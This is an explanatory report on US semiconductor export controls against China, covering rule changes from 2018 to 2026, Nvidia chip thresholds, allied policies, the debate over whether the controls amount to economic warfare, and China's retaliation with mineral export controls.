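# Are US semiconductor export controls economic warfare that raises the risk of US–China conflict?

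## What has the United States restricted, and how has the policy changed since 2018?

US semiconductor export controls are federal rules that bar anyone from sending certain chips, chipmaking machines and related software and know-how to China without a government license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules, and what they cover has changed almost every year. In 2018, BIS was punishing individual Chinese firms. By late 2022, it was restricting all of China's access to the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2025, it has loosened some of those limits and tightened others. US officials describe the controls as a defensive security measure. Chinese officials, along with some scholars who favor a more restrained US foreign policy, call them containment or economic warfare.

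### Making an advanced chip

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI processors, design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialized software, most of which comes from American companies. A factory, or "fab," then builds the chips in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. Other machines inspect the result, since an error in one layer can ruin the chip. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over several months. A packaging plant then cuts the disc into chips and, for AI processors, mounts each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data.

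Lithography, the step that projects the pattern, has the fewest suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest features. ASML also leads in the older deep ultraviolet machines, where its main rival is Nikon of Japan. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are strong in deposition, etching and inspection, and Tokyo Electron of Japan leads in coating. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge processors. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

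Newcomers struggle to copy these firms because so much of the skill comes from practice. ASML worked on extreme ultraviolet light for roughly two decades before fabs could use it in mass production, and its machines depend on specialized suppliers such as the German mirror maker Zeiss. Few companies buy the newest tools, so there is little room for a second or third seller. Such a product or supplier is a chokepoint, meaning that buyers cannot soon replace it and losing access to it does them serious harm. No country holds all the chokepoints, so Washington has needed either help from its allies or laws that reach beyond US borders.

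### How the rules reach a foreign factory

BIS draws its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a license based on the item, the buyer or the use. How it reviews applications matters as much as whether it requires a license. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial," but under "case-by-case" review, officials weigh each application and may well approve it.

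The Entity List names foreign firms and other bodies that can receive controlled exports only under a license, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. To list a buyer, officials need "reasonable cause to believe" that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A committee of several government departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

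Neither tool does much about a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule can reach such a chip because it extends US control to goods that companies make abroad with US technology or equipment. TSMC's fabs use American machines, so its chips can fall under US law without entering the United States. The rule has several versions, each covering a different combination of products, destinations and buyers.

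### From single firms to a whole country

ZTE, a Chinese telecom equipment maker, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to it. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened. The department settled in June for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million in escrow and a new board, and lifted the ban in July.

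BIS put Huawei, a larger Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on the Entity List in May 2019, but the company could still design its own processors and pay TSMC to make them. In May 2020 BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule that covered chips Huawei designed. In August it extended the rule to chips other firms had designed, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. In December BIS added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.

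On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting individual firms to restricting exports to China as a whole. BIS justified the new rule by China's military modernization and its surveillance of citizens. The rule required a license to send China any chip above a set performance level, or any computer containing one. It also covered items for Chinese supercomputers and for fabs in China that make advanced chips, including fabs whose capabilities the exporter did not know. American citizens and companies needed a license to help such fabs, even with equipment that was not American. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, though BIS promised case-by-case review for plants in China that belong to American or allied firms. The rule also added two new foreign direct product rules and tightened a third for 28 Chinese institutions already on the Entity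 List, among them several national supercomputing centers. BIS expected the chip requirement alone to bring in 1,600 more license applications a year.

### The performance threshold

BIS needed a number to separate AI processors from ordinary ones. It took a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplied it by the bit length of each operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the values that the chip handles. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

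312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but 624 × 8 gives 4,992 again, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the 8-bit figure. The A100 exceeded the limit of 4,800 by 4 percent. The 2022 rule also required that a chip exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more to be restricted, and the A100's rate was exactly 600.

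Nvidia avoided the license requirement by designing chips for China that did not meet the second condition, on link speed. The A800 kept the A100's processing score but had a slower link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar modification of the newer H100. Chinese companies could therefore buy the H800 without a license, although its processing score was more than three times that of the A100, which BIS had just restricted.

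In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed condition, and any data-center chip that scored 4,800 or more was now over the limit. The revised rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued together with a second one on chipmaking tools, added a measure called performance density: the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored below the limit. A data-center chip with a score of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest control if its density reached 5.92. A lower band caught data-center chips in either of two ways:

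- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a score of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For this lower band, exporters could use a lighter procedure in which they notified BIS and waited 25 days for any objection.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, which needed no license. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368, which is 32 points below the first threshold of the lower band. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, which is below the second threshold. The formula also didn't include memory, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which is an advantage for running a model that has already been trained.

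| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over the limit from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit, over that of 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit, over that of 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits; license necessary from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Over the limit; case-by-case review from January 2026 |

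The 2023 rule also extended license requirements to a long list of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

### Tools, memory and the diffusion rule

By 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was paying more attention to what China could make for itself. It found that Chinese firms of concern were still buying foreign tools that relied on American technology. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed controls on high-bandwidth memory and created two more foreign direct product rules, one for advanced chipmaking tools bound for China and one for tools going to certain firms on the Entity List. A Japanese or Dutch machine can fall under these rules only because it contains a chip made in a fab with American equipment, and BIS told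 exporters to presume that every chip is. It exempted a list of countries that can control such tools themselves. On the same day as the rule, 2 December 2024, BIS announced that it was adding 140 names to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

The Biden administration issued two further rules in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required fabs and packaging plants to do more checks on the customers whose chips they make. The AI Diffusion Rule went much further, setting license requirements for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which its developer keeps private). Most companies would have had to comply by 15 May 2025, according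 to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. But industry and allied governments protested, and that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Reversals under Trump

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license. The chip still met the published limits, but BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by notice, without rewriting those limits. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses after all, and in August Trump confirmed that, in exchange, Nvidia and its American rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales to China.

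That December, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200's performance score is nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. Chips that score under 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 fits comfortably. AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900 on its published specifications, only just does. The conditions are long:

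- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. License applications for exports to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

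In September 2025, the affiliates rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) paused the rule for a year.

### The rule of November 2026

From November 2023, Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a license to receive advanced chips. BIS repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a data center in Southeast Asia with a different owner could import the chips and sell computing time over the internet to Chinese companies that could not buy them.

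The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which BIS filed on 16 November and which took effect three days later, restricts that arrangement. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among data centers that they run as one system. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, and BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that selects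 what shoppers and social media users see next.

The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American companies with sites in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also narrowed the ways a fab can show that a customer's chip falls outside the controls, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

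Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

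### Congress and the allies

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023, has pressed administrations of both parties. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, objected when Trump let H20 sales resume. In October 2025 the committee called for much broader limits on selling chipmaking tools to China, after finding that Chinese buyers had spent about $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024.

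The House has also passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would write controls on remote access into law. Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips and would have Commerce track where the chips end up. ABC News reports that another bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China in stages. It has kept the company's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019 by withholding the export license. After an understanding with Washington and Tokyo in January 2023, it required licenses for the more advanced deep ultraviolet machines from that September, and it extended the requirement to two older models a year later. It has been slower to stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese fabs already own. Dick Schoof,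 then prime minister, said in August 2024 that the government would take ASML's economic interests into account.

In July 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, under a rule that does not mention China. Both countries preferred to write their own controls rather than have American law govern their companies, and the exemption in the December 2024 rule let them do so.

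South Korea did not get the exemption. Its government had focused mainly on protecting the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, which need a steady supply of American tools. BIS gave the two companies a one-year reprieve in October 2022 and open-ended permission a year later. In August 2025 it announced that the permission would end at the end of the year. It then approved tool shipments for 2026 only, so both companies have to reapply every year.

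## Are the controls economic warfare or a defensive security measure?

American officials faced a similar question in the Cold War, when they and their allies had to decide what to sell to the Soviet Union. Some favored a strategic embargo, which denies a rival only the items that contribute directly and significantly to its military strength. Others favored economic warfare, which denies trade in order to weaken the rival's economy and power as a whole.

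### CoCom and the four tests

The allies debated this in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which they set up in Paris in 1949. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace CoCom to Averell Harriman, whom President Truman had sent to Europe to win support for denying technology to the Soviet bloc. Members met regularly to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the bloc. They never signed a treaty, partly because European governments did not want to be seen restricting trade with the Soviets.

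The political scientist Michael Mastanduno writes in *Economic Containment* (1993) that CoCom began with economic warfare and moved to a strategic embargo by the late 1950s. The United States was slower to narrow its rules. In 1962 Congress restricted exports that could add to a hostile country's "military or economic potential," and it did not center the law on goods that would contribute significantly to military adversaries until 1979.

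Even a narrow embargo was hard to keep from expanding. Washington and its allies agreed that the Soviets should not have supercomputers, but Soviet engineers might have linked many personal computers to get something close. Asked whether CoCom should restrict personal computers too, the allies replied that anyone could buy one on a street corner, as Mastanduno recalled on the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025).

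Writers also disagree about how much the term "economic warfare" covers. The economist Thomas Schelling described export controls as a tool of economic warfare in 1958, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, put CoCom under the same heading and treated economic warfare as a matter of degree. But Troy Perkins, a US official who worked on China policy, wrote in 1950 that even an oil embargo and Soviet-level controls did not amount to "all-out American economic warfare," as ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts. On Schelling's usage the chip controls are economic warfare by definition, and on Perkins's hardly anything short of a total embargo would be. Mastanduno's distinction is more useful here because the answer could go either way. It suggests four tests:

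- How wide is the list of restricted goods?
- Do the restrictions fall on military users or on the whole country?
- Is the aim to limit one capability or the rival's growth in general?
- Would a change in the rival's conduct end the restrictions?

Sanctions are meant to change a target's conduct, and the government imposing them offers to lift them if the target gives way. Containment is a lasting policy of limiting a rival's power whatever its conduct. Dong Jung Kim argues in *Compound Containment* that measures meant to weaken a rival may be difficult to remove because they come with no clear demand, or with one the rival cannot accept. Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, also describes economic warfare as unconditional. But CoCom's embargo was unconditional too, and Førland says its members never intended it to change Soviet conduct. A control that no concession can lift is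 therefore containment, though it need not be economic warfare.

### The American case

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out the reasoning in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced logic and memory chips, and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He called these technologies foundational and said computing was producing new sources of economic growth and also driving military modernization.

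Most of Sullivan's speech was about speeding up American progress through $52 billion for chipmaking, more research and easier visas for scientists. Export controls, however, can widen a lead only by slowing the other side. Sullivan also cited the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had forced the Russians to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He drew the lesson that controls could go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities. That argument is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive account of the policy, although his example was a country at war.

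The administration later used more restrained language. Its slogan, "small yard, high fence," meant strict limits on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, called the chip restrictions tailored and denied Beijing's claim that they were a "technology blockade."

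The United States justifies restricting the whole country, rather than only its military, partly by pointing to military–civil fusion. This Chinese policy, which Xi Jinping has made a priority, aims to share technology, information and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Sullivan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that there is "no meaningful separation" between the two in China, so civilian breakthroughs go straight to the security establishment. AI processors also have no separate military version, so the same chip can train a shopping app's software or model a nuclear explosion.

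Experience with narrower controls supports this argument. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, collect cases in which blacklisted Chinese institutions got the chips anyway. China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which works on nuclear weapons, obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips, including types sold openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A buyer can set up a shell company in days, while American investigators may need years to expose it. Although a supercomputer needs thousands of chips, each one can fit in a shoebox. If exporters cannot tell which customers are buying for the military, they have to treat all customers alike.

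A good objection to part of the security case is that most weapons do not need advanced chips. Bradford, Li and Waxman point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the newest iPhone may use 3-nanometer chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still has systems built on 90-nanometer chips from 20 years ago (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing methods). The security case therefore depends much less on the electronics inside a missile than on what armed forces can do with AI and large simulations, where the newest chips do matter.

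### Supporters who disagree with one another

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has pressed for tighter enforcement. In October 2022, he described that month's policy toward large segments of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill," which was blunter than any official's description. His main complaint since then has been that the US government updates the controls only about once a year, while Chinese buyers look for loopholes every day.

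Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplied some of the evidence for the military rationale. In a 2022 study of Chinese military purchasing records, they identified 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. But in 2021, CSET's Saif Khan had argued for restricting chipmaking tools instead, so that China would keep depending on the United States and its allies for advanced chips. The October 2022 rule restricted the chips as well, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

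Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) puts more weight on allies. In 2023 she argued for a targeted strategy that could work only with other countries' cooperation, and *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) revisits that case in light of China's advances. Her think tank describes such measures as more than protective. CNAS (2026) counts technology denial, along with embargoes, sanctions and trade coercion, as a form of "economic pressure," which it defines as economic statecraft "conducted in an adversarial manner toward a target nation."

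Accounts of the Cold War differ on how much to expect from export controls. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits them with a critical role in the West's victory over the Soviet Union, but Lind and Mastanduno are doubtful. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet spies and smugglers had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb stolen technology held the country back more than CoCom did. China is able to absorb the technology it obtains.

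### Weaponized interdependence

The United States can attempt these controls only because a few companies dominate some steps of chipmaking. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism, which they named "weaponized interdependence", as using control of a central point in an economic network to coerce those who depend on it. Such hubs form for ordinary commercial reasons. A new bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use, and a new chip factory gains most by buying from the most experienced toolmaker.

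A government can exploit a hub by watching what passes through it, as the United States has done with records of international bank transfers, or by cutting others off from it. Either way, the government needs legal power over the hub and officials who know how to use that power. In the chip industry, the foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal power over foreign hubs such as ASML and TSMC.

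The theory also explains why this kind of power can weaken over time. A company has no commercial reason to develop a substitute for a foreign chip if the substitute would be worse and more expensive, but it may have one once it fears losing its supplier. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* calls the result "designing out" and gives the example of Huawei, which deprived Qualcomm, an American company, of 60 million chipset sales in 2024 by replacing its chips in the Mate 60 Pro phone. Rivals can also copy the method and look for hubs of their own.

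Dallas (2024) adds that a chokepoint works only if the supply chain is linear, with no way around the chokepoint, and the rival needs the final product to reach its goal. Chinese AI developers have challenged the second condition by linking larger numbers of weaker chips. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quote estimated that a Chinese company could need 3,000 or more H800s to match 1,000 H100s, which is expensive but possible.

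Farrell and Newman apply the idea to the chip controls in their 2023 book, *Underground Empire*. They compare Washington to "a spider at the heart of a global web," able to wrap an adversary's economy in its strands. The comparison is partly a warning that overuse could set off a spiral of retaliation and drive others out of the web. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that the web is that strong. They expect the dominant country to keep adding restrictions that have little to do with the chokepoint, until its partners lose interest in enforcing them.

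### China's case, and the law

Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to stop their country from developing. In March 2023, five months after the chip rule, Xi told business delegates in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He was speaking of Western policy in general. Observers noticed the remark because he seldom criticized the United States by name.

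On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS filed its rule on remote access, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the US chip controls "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo said Washington had overstretched the idea of national security, interfered in China's trade with other countries and suppressed its high-tech industries without justification.

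The complaint about jurisdiction accurately describes the rules, which do govern sales between foreign companies. "Coercion" is a less accurate term because coercion involves a demand, and for most of their history the chip controls have come with no demand that China could satisfy. Xi's word, "containment", better describes a policy without such a demand.

None of this makes the controls an act of war under international law. The United Nations Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and in 1945 its drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban to economic measures. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua, a far broader measure than the chip controls, did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

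China instead challenged the controls under trade law, filing a complaint with the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, but they let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including when goods are traded to supply a military establishment or when there is an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when this exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether an emergency existed. On 9 December 2022, three days before China's complaint, other panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminum did not qualify for the exception.

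The chip controls are more closely connected to military supply than the metal tariffs were, so China could not count on the same result. Even if it won, it might be unable to enforce the ruling. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

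### The restraint critique

A lawful measure can still be hostile. Jake Werner, a historian at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, distinguishes competition from exclusion. Companies and countries can compete hard under rules that leave both sides room to grow, whereas exclusion shuts one side out of the markets and technologies it needs to grow. Werner thinks American policy toward China has moved toward exclusion.

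Critics argue that advanced chips are a general input to a modern economy, so denying them to a country slows its development, whatever the motive. Sullivan's own speech supports this, since he called computing a source of economic growth. Defenders reply that the rule did not restrict most chips, including nearly all those in cars, appliances and phones, and that the two countries still traded about $580 billion of goods in 2024. Kim's definition supports the defenders, because he reserves "compound containment," his term for military containment combined with economic denial, for policies designed to reduce *major* economic exchanges with the rival.

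Critics also say that American aims go beyond military power, and the aims of some members of Congress clearly do. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Missouri Republican, used the reasoning of economic warfare when he argued that the trade deficit helps China build up its military and concluded, "We've got to stop everything going to China." Members of Congress do not write BIS rules, but they press the people who do. One former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily fight to keep the range of restricted technologies small.

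The controls also lack a condition for ending them. If no change in Chinese conduct would lift them, Beijing has little reason to offer one. Defenders can answer that the danger comes from what China's armed forces could do with the chips, and that no promise about their use would be easy to verify. This is a fair reply, but in making it they concede the point about containment. They have a stronger answer to the claim that American restrictions created China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing announced its "Made in China 2025" plan, with domestic chips among its aims, in 2015.

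Mastanduno, who drew the distinction, takes a position between the two camps. He told the podcast that controls are worth the effort if Washington keeps the list short, spares its allies and expects only a modest benefit. Yet Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, describe what lies ahead as a "long, grinding campaign of economic warfare."

### Applying the tests

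The October 2022 rule resembled a strategic embargo in the items it covered, which were AI processors, supercomputers and the means of making advanced chips. The list has grown considerably since then, with the December 2024 rule alone adding 24 types of chipmaking equipment, but it still excludes most of the chips that China imports.

The rule applied to any buyer in China, not just military users, so it went well beyond a strategic embargo. Military–civil fusion may explain why officials thought this necessary, but the rule still covered civilian buyers.

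The aim of the controls is harder to judge. BIS cited military modernization and surveillance. Bradford and colleagues write that US officials wanted to cut off the chips that power China's military and surveillance systems "as well as its broader economy," though that last phrase may describe only what the chips power, not what officials meant to harm. Sullivan's standard matters more, because a lead "as large as possible" has no natural stopping point, while an effort only to deny China a particular weapon would have one.

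BIS named no change in Chinese conduct that would get the rule lifted. The 2022 policy was therefore containment of one group of technologies rather than of an entire economy. In *US economic statecraft and great power competition* (2022), Lee and Maher call this kind of policy "technological containment" and distinguish it from the economic containment of the Soviet Union. Their article, published four days before the rule, described American containment measures against specific Chinese companies, an approach the rule extended to China as a whole.

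The paid H200 sales fit neither side's description. If the chip would make a serious difference to China's military, taking 25 percent of the revenue does nothing to reduce the danger. But a government waging economic warfare would not sell its rival a processor far more powerful than the one it had tried to block eight months earlier. Some of the conditions do serve security, such as the duty to screen customers, and the cap on Chinese volumes helps preserve an American lead. Another argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this argument for the weaker H20 in July 2025, when he said he wanted those developers "addicted" to American technology, a position close to Khan's but far from Sullivan's.

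Mastanduno has a third category, tactical linkage, in which a government loosens or tightens trade to get something in return. It fits the events of 2025 better than either embargo or warfare. Washington restricted the H20 and chip-design software that spring and relented by August, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. China could now get a control lifted through its conduct in trade talks, which had nothing to do with its army. Mastanduno told the Texas National Security Review podcast that allies who had restricted their own companies' sales at American request objected that Washington was bargaining with a security measure.

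The remote-access rule of November 2026 again restricts Chinese companies in general, wherever they rent computing power, but it exempts commercial recommender systems. For that use, at least, American officials decided they could tell civilian computing from military computing.

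## How has China responded, and did its retaliation escalate the dispute?

Chinese officials have answered the US controls by restricting exports of their own, mostly minerals that American manufacturers need, and by trying to make China less dependent on foreign chips. The mineral restrictions had little effect on US policy until 2025, when a shortage of rare earths stopped production lines in American car plants and US officials began to bargain over their own controls.

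### From Micron to the mineral ban

China's first countermeasure was to restrict purchases from Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips. China's internet regulator opened a security review of the company on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its controls on chipmaking equipment. On 21 May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. They could buy from Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese suppliers instead, so the ban did China little harm.

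On 3 July 2023, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's export controls, announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from 1 August, according to Mayer Brown's *China Imposes New Export Controls on Two Minerals* (2023). Gallium is used in radio and power chips, and germanium in fiber-optic cable and infrared lenses. China supplied 94 percent of the world's gallium and 83 percent of its germanium, according to European Commission figures cited by DW.

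The licenses covered exports to every country, and the United States was not the only likely target. The Dutch government had published its rule on ASML's machines three days earlier, and Egypt Independent reported that a China Daily editorial suggested critics ask the Netherlands about its own export list. One expert quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China curbs a 'potential bargaining chip' to counter US-led semiconductor ban* said Beijing probably hoped to trade the minerals for a partial rollback of the chip controls. Instead, BIS tightened the chip rules that October, and three days later China announced stricter licensing for graphite, a battery material.

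In August 2024 MOFCOM added antimony, which manufacturers use in ammunition and flame retardants, to its export licensing requirements. On 3 December, the day after BIS announced new US controls, MOFCOM went beyond licensing. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), in CSET's translation, prohibits exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users. It also refuses, "in principle," all exports to the United States of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. In the same notice, MOFCOM threatened anyone in any country who passes such Chinese goods on to an American buyer.

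| Chinese measure | Date | Last major US step | Days between | What China was answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on buying from Micron | 21 May 2023 | Chip rule, 7 October 2022 | 226 | Chip controls, probably |
| Gallium and germanium licenses | 3 July 2023 | Chip rule, 7 October 2022 | 269 | US, Dutch and Japanese chip controls |
| Graphite licenses | 20 October 2023 | Chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 3 | Chip controls |
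| Antimony licenses | 15 August 2024 | Chip rules, 17 October 2023 | 303 | No clear trigger |
| Mineral ban | 3 December 2024 | Tool and memory rules, 2 December 2024 | 1 | Chip controls |
| Licenses for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 2 | Tariffs |
| Nexperia export stoppage | 4 October 2025 | Affiliates rule, 30 September 2025 | 4 | The Dutch government |
| Wider rare earth controls | 9 October 2025 | Affiliates rule, 30 September 2025 | 9 | Export controls |

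### What the mineral controls cost

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimated in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) that a complete cutoff of Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce US gross domestic product by $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. The central estimate is only about 0.01 percent of the economy, and nearly all of it comes from gallium. The USGS model first estimates how far a cutoff would reduce supply and raise prices, allowing for stockpiles and spare capacity elsewhere. It then calculates how about 400 American industries could keep their output as close to normal as possible with the metal that remains.

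The model also predicted that gallium prices could rise by more than 150 percent and germanium prices by 26 percent, according to Metal Tech News (2024). In the first year of the ban, germanium prices rose far more than gallium prices. The average price of American gallium imports was about 30 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Those imports grew from 11,000 to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, even though China still accounted for 99 percent of primary production. The European price of germanium metal rose from $1,991 to $4,100 per kilogram, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), and American imports of the metal fell by 67 percent.

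The mismatch arose partly because the model assumed China would stop exporting to everyone. China came fairly close with germanium, as its total exports fell from 36,656 kilograms in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,520 in the same months of 2025. The gallium ban applied only to the United States, and traders found ways around it. An American dealer told Reuters that agents in China shipped about 200 kilograms of gallium a month through another Asian country, with labels such as "iron" or "art supplies" (BNN Bloomberg, *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban*, 2025).

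Antimony followed a similar route. Chinese exports to the United States fell by 99.9 percent in the first quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). But from December to April, American companies imported 3,834 metric tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony. American buyers broke no US law by importing it, but they paid record prices.

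The ban may have added little to the earlier licensing requirements. CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls it largely symbolic, because direct shipments of gallium and germanium metal to the United States had already stopped and antimony exports had fallen by 97 percent. But the ban showed that Beijing was willing to single out the United States.

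### Rare earths and the affiliates rule

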